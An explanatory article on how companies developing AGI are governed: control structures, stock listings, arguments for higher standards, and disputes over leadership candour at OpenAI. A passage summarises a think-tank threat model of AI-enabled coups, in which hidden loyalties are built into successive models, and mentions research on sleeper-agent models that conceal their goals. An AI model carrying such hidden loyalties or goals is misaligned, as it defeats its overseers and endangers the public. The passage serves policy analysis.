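# Governance standards for companies developing AGI: leadership integrity, board independence and conflicts of interest

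## How the companies building AGI are governed

Governance standards for AGI developers are rules, some legally binding and some voluntary, for the people who run companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. They cover who may lead such a company, who appoints and removes its leaders, which private interests those leaders must disclose or give up, and who can overrule them. The subject reached the general public on 17 November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

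Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Several companies name it as their goal, but there is no agreed test for it. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves open what counts as "most" and who would decide. A rule that took effect "at AGI" would need someone to declare that AGI had been reached. Lawmakers have preferred a term they can measure, "frontier developer", which means a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. California's 2025 frontier AI law sets the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

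Five American companies dominate the debate. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Anthropic makes Claude. Alphabet, the parent of Google, owns Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, makes the Muse models. In early 2026, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX took over his AI company xAI, which makes Grok.

### Shareholders, directors and officers

In an American company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, usually once a year. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, sets the chief executive's pay and approves the largest decisions. The chief executive and the other officers, such as the president and the finance chief, run the business. They decide whom to hire, what to train and, unless the board has reserved that decision, when a model is ready for the public.

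The board has the power to dismiss a chief executive, so anyone else who wants one removed has to go through the directors. This applies even to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its directors. According to NDTV Profit, the trustees can replace those directors but cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

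A chair leads the board and usually sets its agenda, which matters when the board reviews the chief executive's performance. Mark Zuckerberg is both chairman and chief executive of Meta, according to Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), and Musk holds both posts at SpaceX. Anthropic's chair is its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, is from outside its management and leads the boards of both the company and its nonprofit parent, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026).

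Shareholders vote by the share and not by the head, and a company may issue classes of shares with unequal votes. Owning a company and controlling it can therefore come far apart. Zuckerberg has about 60.6% of the votes at Meta and 13.4% of the ownership, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026). A majority of that kind does not even need a meeting. On 19 October 2026 Meta's board approved a new class of shares without votes. The next day, as Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) records, holding companies with 56.1% of the votes signed a written consent, and the other shareholders received a notice that the matter was settled. (Those holding companies are Zuckerberg's, and the lower figure leaves out shares that he controls in other ways.)

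### What directors owe, and how courts judge them

Directors and officers have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty toward those they serve. They must inform themselves before they decide, and they must put the company's interest ahead of their own. A director who stands to gain from a contract with the company, for example, should not be the one to approve it.

In practice, courts give directors wide discretion. Most large American companies register in Delaware, where judges apply the business judgment rule. They presume that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A plaintiff must overturn that presumption, for example by showing gross negligence, before the court will consider the merits of the decision. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against the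 directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, who had approved its sale after a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. Delaware's legislature responded the following year by letting companies write into their charters that directors need not pay damages for carelessness, and most big companies did so.

Courts treat disloyalty more harshly. When the directors who approved a deal had a personal stake in it, the court drops the presumption and may require them to prove that both the price and the process were fair. A charter cannot excuse directors from damages for disloyalty.

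For an AI company, this means a judge would ask whether the directors studied a model's risks before they backed its release and whether any of them had a private interest in the outcome, but not whether the release was wise. A board that read the safety reports and then made a bad decision is unlikely to lose a shareholder lawsuit.

Texas, where SpaceX has had its legal home since February 2024, gives directors even more latitude. They are liable only for fraud, intentional misconduct, acts beyond the company's legal powers or knowing violations of law, according to *Why SpaceX's S-1 Is the Century's Most Important Corporate Document*, from the newsletter amuse on X. The newsletter is partisan and admires the arrangement, but critics of the Texas rule describe it in much the same way. The two sides disagree about whether directors should also be liable for gross negligence.

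### Three legal forms and five companies

Directors' duties depend on the kind of organisation they serve. A nonprofit has no owners, and its directors must use whatever it earns for its stated purpose. An ordinary corporation may also do good, but its directors serve the company for the benefit of its shareholders. A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter.

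OpenAI combines two of these. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and a PBC has owned its business since a restructuring in October 2025. Stokel-Walker reports that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the PBC's shares but appoints and removes all its directors.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its first public sale of shares, the company's purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, in which the seven co-founders cast 50.1% of the votes through an entity called the Founder LLC.

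Alphabet is an ordinary Delaware corporation whose shareholders elect the whole board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have for years together held a little over half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders, so its chief executive answers to Alphabet's management.

Meta is also an ordinary Delaware corporation, and Zuckerberg's majority settles every election to its board.

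xAI is now part of SpaceX, a Texas corporation, so nobody outside SpaceX has a say in who runs xAI. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026) sets out a charter with two classes of shares. The class with ten votes a share elects a majority of the directors on its own, and Musk holds most of that class. He can also elect the remaining directors as long as he has most of the votes overall, and press estimates at the time of the filing gave him about 85%.

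So outside investors, who put in most of the money, cannot choose a majority of the board at any of the five companies against the wishes of a founder, a foundation or a trust. At Alphabet, this assumes that Page and Brin vote together. Control is largely separate from ownership at Anthropic, where the co-founders own about 10% of the company, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), and the trustees' one special share gives them no claim on its profits.

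### What a stock-exchange listing adds

A company lists when its shares start trading on a stock exchange, usually through an initial public offering (IPO), in which shares are sold to the general public for the first time. It must then follow the exchange's rules and the disclosure rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets.

Every listed company among the five trades on Nasdaq, the New York exchange. Nasdaq requires a majority of a company's directors to be independent, meaning they are not employees and have no ties to the company that could bias their judgment. Independent directors must also set the chief executive's pay and choose the candidates for the board. An audit committee made up entirely of independent directors oversees the accounts and the outside auditor. Nasdaq gives a newly listed company up to a year to meet most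 of these requirements.

Nasdaq considers a company "controlled" if one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for electing directors. A controlled company doesn't need a majority of independent directors on its board, or independent directors in charge of pay and nominations. It must still have an audit committee, and its independent directors must still meet regularly without managers present.

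SpaceX said in its Form S-1 that it will be a controlled company and intends to use the exemptions available to such companies. Anthropic is also a controlled company, but a trust elects most of its board, whereas at SpaceX the chief executive does. An investor can therefore learn little from the label alone about who the controller is or what the controller wants. Meta qualifies because Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes. Alphabet's status is less clear because neither Page nor Brin has a majority alone, and Nasdaq counts shareholders as a group only if they have publicly declared that they act as one.

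No exemption applies to disclosure. A listed company publishes audited accounts every year, unaudited accounts every quarter, and a report within four business days of certain major events. In its Form 8-K, which is a report of this last kind, Meta disclosed an agreement that restricts how Zuckerberg may sell his own shares. The agreement was signed the day after the board approved the new shares.

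Companies going public begin disclosing information before the first day of trading. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's amended registration document disclosed an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The document also disclosed commitments of about $895.4 billion for purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, against $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. These figures matter for governance because directors who must find that much money have a strong reason to want models on the market. But securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so a safety problem that would not move the share price can stay inside the company unless another law requires its publication.

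### Who is listed

As of December 2026, four of the five companies are publicly traded. Google listed in August 2004 and Facebook, now Meta, in May 2012. SpaceX listed on 12 June 2026 (Popa, 2026, *SpaceX rings the bell on its record Nasdaq debut*) and raised $75 billion. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion and broke SpaceX's record. The Paypers called Anthropic the first frontier AI company to list, which is true only if you exclude companies that also have other businesses.

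OpenAI has not gone public. It announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted its registration document to the SEC, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). A confidential filing lets the regulator comment on a draft before investors or competitors see it, but the company must publish the document at least 15 days before marketing the shares. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the listing would come in 2027 or sooner, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. By early December the company had not set a date, according to NTV's Turkish report *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026).

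In the meantime, outsiders know much less about OpenAI than about Anthropic. That autumn they learned about its finances largely from press reports of internal information. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026) relays two. One was a *Wall Street Journal* report that annualised revenue had stayed at roughly $50 billion through November, about 20% below the company's internal goal. The other was CNBC's report of a staff memo it had seen, in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made revenue the most important business measure and told employees to prepare for the scrutiny that public companies face. Outsiders know just as little about the board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to know how well such a company is governed, because the law requires it to publish so little.

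## Why AGI developers might owe a higher standard than other companies

AGI developers owe the public roughly what any other large company does, apart from their duties under the disclosure laws that a few states have passed since 2025. Anyone arguing for a higher standard has to explain how training an AI model differs from building aircraft or running a bank, since those businesses can also seriously harm people who have no dealings with them.

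The best-known demand for a higher standard came in June 2025 from two American watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project. They wrote on their website, *The OpenAI Files* (2025), that outsiders should demand "exceptionally high standards" of the front-runners in AGI development, and that those companies should demand the same of themselves. The site collects criticism of OpenAI and its leaders from lawsuits, news reports and former employees. Much of it had already appeared in the press, as Nolan (2025) noted in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*. Readers can assess the call for higher standards without accepting the allegations about Altman.

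The Tech Oversight Project wanted OpenAI to vet its leaders carefully for integrity and conflicts of interest, and to make binding promises to share the benefits of AI. Its press release *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also asked OpenAI to keep its mission ahead of profit and to keep its cap on investors' returns, which limited them to no more than 100 times the money invested. The restructuring of October 2025 ended the cap, but the nonprofit kept its power to appoint the board, and OpenAI accepted that its mission comes first in decisions about safety and security. According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the original restructuring plan, that rule does not explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

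OpenAI had used similar language in its 2018 charter, writing "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promising to minimise conflicts of interest "among our employees and stakeholders". Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, inferred a legal obligation to every reader of the Files. That goes too far, because normally an attorney general, not a member of the public, can enforce the duties of a nonprofit's directors. OpenAI's promises also apply only to OpenAI, so a case for holding Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX to the same standard has to rest on what those companies do.

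The case for holding AGI developers to a higher standard than other companies needs five premises: harms from advanced AI would fall mostly on people outside the company, some mistakes would be irreversible, outsiders cannot see what the company knows, the technology could give great power to the people who run it, and internal rules can reduce these dangers without too great a burden. The fifth premise is the hardest to support.

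### Who pays for a mistake

Shareholders cannot lose more than they put in. If a model helped someone spread a disease or shut down a power grid, most of the harm would fall on people who had never bought a share or used the product. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if designed badly. He thinks nuclear materials may soon be a better comparison.

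Companies in other industries harm outsiders too, and the usual remedy is a lawsuit. Lawsuits work against AI companies up to a point. Fortune (2026) reported that several suits against OpenAI and Altman allege negligence and wrongful death. But a plaintiff has to trace the harm to the defendant, and the defendant has to be able to pay. After a pandemic or a very large cyberattack, victims would struggle to prove the cause, and the damage could exceed everything the company owned. Meanwhile, OpenAI's investors keep the gains from a risky release that turns out well, and those gains have had no cap since the company replaced its capped stakes with ordinary shares.

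Most software mistakes are easy to fix. In 2019, for example, OpenAI hesitated to publish the weights of GPT-2, an early language model (weights are the numbers a model learns in training). In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls that worry misplaced, but says it led OpenAI to "iterative deployment", releasing models step by step and learning from what goes wrong. This method suits errors that stay small and can be reversed. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that strangers have downloaded or a pathogen that has been released. Altman partly accepts this, and expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers on serious safety problems before it goes further.

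Irreversible harm matters for governance because lawsuits, shareholder votes and newspaper investigations come too late to prevent it. Someone has to be able to stop a release beforehand, and in the United States that is still mostly someone inside the company.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can test a model once it is public, but they know much less about models a company uses only internally, or about what the directors heard before approving a release. Former employees could fill some of the gap. But according to a Vox report that the two watchdog groups quote, until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped those terms after the report.

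Lawmakers have since narrowed the gap. Amodei lists transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, all of which Anthropic supported. These laws are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report critical incidents. But the company still runs the tests and writes the documents, and Amodei now wants the law to require qualified third parties to test the most powerful models.

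### The power of the people in charge

Advanced AI might make the companies that develop it hard to overrule, a risk that unsafe drugs do not pose with their manufacturers. The people who run AI companies have raised this concern themselves. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei called AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. He pointed out that they control large data centres, know more than anyone about using the models, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to brainwash. In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026), he said that power had gathered in a few hands "almost overnight, almost by accident". Altman's principles open with a promise to resist this concentration of power.

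*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes the most extreme version of this worry. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse. A leader with sufficiently advanced AI could replace them with systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could also have those systems build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones, until a customer such as an army deployed a model that had it. Or he could let only himself and a few allies use the strongest models for hacking, weapons design and strategy.

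These scenarios are thought experiments that assume AI far more capable than any that existed when Forethought published in April 2025, but two parts of them are real. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies, so fewer engineers may be in a position to notice or refuse an improper order.

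If the chief executive is a possible source of danger, the rules have to bind that person too. Forethought recommends audits for hidden loyalties, security that protects against senior executives as well as intruders, and sharing strong capabilities with several independent parties. It acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, and it puts more hope in those that no single person can remove, such as government oversight.

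### What experts recommended in 2023

There is little evidence on whether internal rules would reduce these dangers, but better evidence on which rules specialists wanted. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 people from AI labs, universities, think tanks and other organisations to rate 50 statements about what AGI labs should do. Fifty-one answered, 25 of them from the labs. The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023, half a year before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

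Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average across all 50 was 1.39, and most respondents agreed with every statement but one. Ninety-eight percent wanted labs to assess risks before releasing a model, to test it for dangerous capabilities and to let outsiders audit it. The statements about how a lab should govern itself drew solid but weaker support:

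| What labs should do | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Pause development if they detect dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| Have a risk committee on the board | 1.4 |
| Appoint a chief risk officer | 1.4 |
| Publish their governance structure | 1.4 |
| Have an internal audit team | 1.3 |
| Commission outside audits of their governance | 1.3 |
| Check the background of directors, senior executives and key employees | 1.3 |
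| Notify a government before releasing a powerful model | 0.9 |

Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that any lab had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team at the time.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The statements were abstract and did not mention downsides, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that this raised the scores. They also chose mostly respondents with a record in AGI safety and governance, and did not ask for reasons. Lab employees agreed with the list more than academics did overall, but gave lower ratings to two of the measures that would burden a lab most. They rated pausing at 1.4, against 1.9 among everyone else, and notifying a government at 0.5, against 1.5 among academics. The groups were small, and neither difference was statistically significant.

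Companies have since adopted some of the practices on the list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now routinely test their major models for dangerous capabilities, which was just beginning in 2023. The OpenAI Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release. When the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *OpenAI* appeared after the restructuring, the committee had four part-time volunteer members and no permanent staff. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to its board. Anthropic went further than a risk committee by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of its directors. None of these bodies has existed long enough to show whether it prevents harm.

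### Would ordinary law and a regulator be enough?

Boeing's directors serve its shareholders under ordinary company law, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether its planes may fly. Governments could likewise regulate AI models and leave the companies' governance alone. Under Amodei's own proposal, which borrows from the FAA, outside experts would test powerful models for four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and the government could block a model that failed.

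Regulators depend on what a company's staff tell them, and whether staff tell the truth depends partly on the company's leaders. In 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the plane's flight-control software. AI regulators would also struggle to keep up with the technology. Amodei thinks that policy is at least a year behind it, and warns that a rigid list of requirements can make a company spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter very little. If lawmakers take his advice and regulate only a few well-understood risks, companies will be responsible for handling the rest themselves.

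Company law alone offers a weaker basis for a higher standard. Delaware law lets even the directors of a public benefit corporation choose profit over purpose, according to Tech Policy Press. When *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* appeared in 2025, no court had held a Delaware company of this kind liable for failing its public mission. In July 2025, an advisory commission that OpenAI had convened concluded that the technology was "too consequential" for a corporation alone to govern, according to AP News' *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight*.

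The case for exceptional internal standards at AGI developers is strongest where no regulator has the power to block a release. If Congress created such a regulator, the case would weaken because the board would have much less responsibility.

### Guardians who answer to no owner

If a company gives the last word to trustees or a nonprofit board, those people may lose nothing if they are wrong, whereas shareholders lose money when a company fails and can replace directors who perform badly. A small group that has authority over very powerful AI and answers to nobody is close to the danger that Forethought describes, even if its members have excellent intentions. Amodei accepts the general point, writing that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI and that each needs checks.

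Shareholders can be unaccountable too, though. At Meta and SpaceX, the shareholder who can replace the directors is also the chief executive, so the realistic alternative to an unaccountable trustee is often an unaccountable founder. Companies can also limit their guardians' powers. A committee that can delay a release, but cannot order one or use the model itself, could seize little power. The standards that the watchdog groups propose for chief executives, such as vetting for conflicts of interest, make just as much sense for trustees.

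The remaining part of the objection concerns legitimacy. Altman writes that democratic processes, "not just" AI labs, should settle the key decisions about AI, but he does not describe such a process. Newsday, reporting on OpenAI's advisory commission, noted that people have few ways to influence the companies that control much of AI development. A more careful board would not give them more influence.

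### The objection from competition

A company that stops to check its models may lose to a less careful one, which then builds AGI. Quartz drew that lesson from Amodei's January essay, concluding that the prize is so large that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. In a May 2025 letter defending its restructuring to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) questioned its critics' motives, writing that many of its most powerful detractors, including Musk, "stand to massively profit if OpenAI falters". The two watchdog groups state that they took no money or direction from Musk, Anthropic, Meta, Google or any other competitor, but their demands could still help a rival.

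The objection that higher standards would make an AGI developer less competitive applies to the power to halt a release, but not to most rules about integrity and conflicts of interest. Halting a release can make a company lose its lead, whereas vetting a director, or keeping one with a conflict of interest out of a vote, hardly delays a model.

A company bound by a higher standard might also find it harder to raise money. According to *The OpenAI Files*, OpenAI acknowledged that some investors had made their funding conditional on changes to its structure, including unlimited returns. Anthropic's share offering, however, broke the record despite the trust's power over its board. The size of the offering doesn't show whether investors don't mind that power or doubt that the trustees will ever use it against them.

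Common rules would best answer the objection that higher standards put a company at a disadvantage, because its rivals would have to meet them too. Amodei wants such rules in the United States and compatible ones among allied democracies. He relies on chip export controls to deal with competition from China, and credits them with much of America's lead.

OpenAI's charter made a more radical pledge to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Two respondents to the 2023 survey independently proposed that every lab adopt a similar clause. Altman's 2026 principles do not repeat the pledge, and heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes a general shift away from the charter's emphasis on AGI and its long-term risks. 80,000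 Hours maintains that the charter, including the pledge, is still binding. Even if it is, OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough to qualify.

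## Leadership integrity: candour, kept commitments and fitness for office

Many of AGI developers' safety promises will hold only if their leaders choose to keep them. OpenAI's leaders would decide whether a rival was careful enough to deserve their help, and Anthropic's leaders decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. People often argue about whether these leaders have integrity, usually without agreeing on what would count as evidence.

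For governance, integrity has to mean conduct that other people can check. A leader of an AGI developer has it if he or she:

- tells the board the truth in full, including facts the directors would not know to ask about;
- keeps public commitments, or announces a change before acting on it;
- follows the company's own safety rules, without private exemptions;
- does not punish people who report problems.

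An investigator with access to the company's records can check each of these. She can compare what the board heard with what staff wrote to each other, a model's release date with the date of its safety review, and an employee's dismissal with what they had recently reported.

Candour requires more than not lying. In *Wingate v Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2018), a case about the discipline of English lawyers, the Court of Appeal held that integrity is broader than honesty and includes taking particular care not to mislead. A chief executive who says nothing false but knowingly leaves the directors with a false impression fails this test.

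Integrity is also easy to confuse with competence, likeability or agreement with the board. A capable, well-liked manager can still mislead the directors. A chief executive who argues for a faster release, loses the argument and complies has integrity, even if the board dislikes his views. Directors can persuade themselves that someone whose strategy they oppose must be dishonest, which is a good reason to ask the directors for evidence.

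### What OpenAI's board said about Altman

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, the company announced that a board review had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The four directors who voted to dismiss him gave no examples. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

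Other statements that week made the charge look weaker. WIRED reported in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* that an internal memo had ruled out "malfeasance" as the reason. Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim chief executive, asked the directors why they had acted and then wrote that they "did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". Neither statement contradicts the board's finding, because a chief executive can withhold information from directors without stealing or disagreeing with them about safety. But the public had only the board's word for its finding, and the company reversed the dismissal within days.

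### Documents, testimony and anonymous accounts

The most detailed documents are memos that Sutskever sent to three other directors that autumn as disappearing messages. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz obtained them for a *New Yorker* investigation, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026). Sutskever had compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents, with his own commentary. One memo opens by listing "Lying" first among the things Altman allegedly did consistently.

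The messages are good evidence of what executives told each other at the time, but the commentary is a one-sided accusation. Sutskever himself weakened it in October 2025, in a deposition (sworn testimony before a trial) for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said most of the screenshots had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had believed some of her claims without asking the people concerned. He also said an inexperienced board had rushed the process.

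IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reported that Farrow and Marantz also had more than 200 pages of documents relating to a close colleague of Altman's. The colleague was Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), the reporters described the staff memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Sutskever and Amodei now run competitors of OpenAI, though they wrote their notes while working there.

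Murati gave the most specific sworn testimony, in a recorded deposition that jurors in Musk's suit watched in May 2026 (summarised in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". According to the *New Yorker* investigation, when Murati asked the general counsel, Jason Kwon, about the supposed clearance, he replied on Slack that he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. An OpenAI representative told the magazine that the matter was not a big deal.

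This is the best-supported allegation, because a named witness repeated it under oath and a message from the time is consistent with it. It concerns one model, and Altman may have misunderstood his lawyers. If he didn't, he failed to follow the company's own safety rules and misled a senior colleague.

Toner made the broadest public case against Altman in May 2024, on The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She accused him of withholding information for years and, in some cases, of "outright lying to the board". Her examples vary in strength. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) highlighted that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. But OpenAI had launched it as a modest research preview and did not foresee its success, so the managers may not have thought it worth the board's time. Altman's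 failure to tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies, is harder to excuse, because he presented himself to the board as a director without a financial interest.

Toner's claims about safety reviews matter most. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, from the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the details. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The committee's records could confirm or refute both claims, but OpenAI has not published them.

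Some of the harshest accusations came from people who did not give their names. In an *Economist* article of May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote that several senior leaders had privately told the board of "grave concerns" and believed that Altman had cultivated "a toxic culture of lying", as BGR reported. Some of these accusations now have named sources, in Murati's testimony and Sutskever's memos. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* draws on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, over 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff. According to an account of the book in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), some members of Amodei's team concluded that OpenAI's 2019 deal gave Microsoft more access to its technology than Altman had told them. Outsiders cannot question unnamed sources or learn what they stand to gain. Their accounts gain some weight when many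 of them describe the same habit over several years, though colleagues who talk to each other can come to share a mistaken view.

Murati and Sutskever then complicated their own case by signing the staff letter that demanded Altman's return, which Murati was the first to sign. She explained under oath that the company was at risk of falling apart. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, and many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis threatened. Altman credited a team that shared one mission when the podcaster Raj Shamani asked him in November 2026 what he had done right, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). The letter is good evidence that the staff valued him, but most signers had never been in a board meeting, so it is poor evidence about what he told the directors.

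### Altman's and OpenAI's replies

Soon after Toner gave her account, Altman said at a conference that he respectfully but very significantly disagreed with her recollection. Toner said that he had lied to other directors to push her off the board, after she co-wrote a research paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. In March 2024 Altman apologised for how he had treated a director who he believed was harming the company, and said he should have shown more grace and care, but he did not admit to lying.

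He also gave the *New Yorker*'s reporters numerous interviews, as Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) noted. He told them the criticism reflected a tendency to avoid conflict, especially early in his career. In a blog post that April, after an attack on his home, he wrote that he was not proud of this trait or of how he had handled his dispute with the former board. At the trial in May, he testified that he considered himself an honest and trustworthy businessman.

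Someone who hates conflict may tell each person what they want to hear, and this explanation fits much of the evidence without requiring a plan to deceive. It affects how much to blame Altman, but it matters less to a director deciding whether a model is ready, because she is misinformed either way.

OpenAI's strongest reply came from the directors who replaced those who left. In the *Economist* in May 2024, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the economist and former Treasury secretary, rejected Toner and McCauley's claims. They wrote that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman highly forthcoming and collegial with his managers. Their account is first-hand, and neither had been involved in the quarrel. But it covers only the period after Altman's dismissal, when he knew his candour was under scrutiny, and it does not address the specific claims about GPT-4.

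### The WilmerHale review

The deal that brought Altman back included an investigation. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out, and Taylor and Summers oversaw it. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024, OpenAI published a short summary of their conclusions and declared its full confidence in Altman, who rejoined the board.

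According to that summary, the former board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. WilmerHale also criticised the directors for moving too fast, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. It found that they had the authority to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

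OpenAI can cite the summary against the theory that directors had discovered a hidden danger, while the former directors can cite it as confirming the reason they gave at the time, that they could not trust what Altman told them. The summary does not settle whether they were right. Its finding that his conduct did not *require* dismissal leaves open whether he had been candid, and it does not mention the GPT-4 approvals, the India test or the startup fund.

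The missing detail may not exist in writing, since the *New Yorker* investigation found that WilmerHale briefed Taylor and Summers orally and never produced a written report. Companies have ordinary reasons to avoid one, because opponents in court may obtain it, and Musk had sued OpenAI a week earlier. But other boards have published such findings while facing lawsuits. In 2017 the independent directors of Wells Fargo released a report of more than 100 pages on the bank's fake-accounts scandal, which blamed former executives by name. OpenAI's later directors, its regulators and the public have to take the review's conclusions on trust, even though the review examined whether the company's leader was trustworthy.

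### Staff who report problems

OpenAI's record on protecting people who raise concerns is also disputed. When Vox exposed exit terms that put departing staff's shares at risk, Altman wrote that he had not known about them and was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' shares. He may have signed them without reading them, as busy executives often do. But under a strict standard of integrity, not knowing what one's company threatens its staff with is still a failure, though a lesser one than lying about it.

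In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers. They also feared that the company would retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI denied all this and said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information.

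Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can enforce a real rule selectively. An investigator would check how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the same rule but had not criticised anyone. OpenAI has that information, and a board committee independent of management could ask for it.

### When a company changes a promise

Anthropic's case differs in that the facts are undisputed. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this promise with a weaker one, to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

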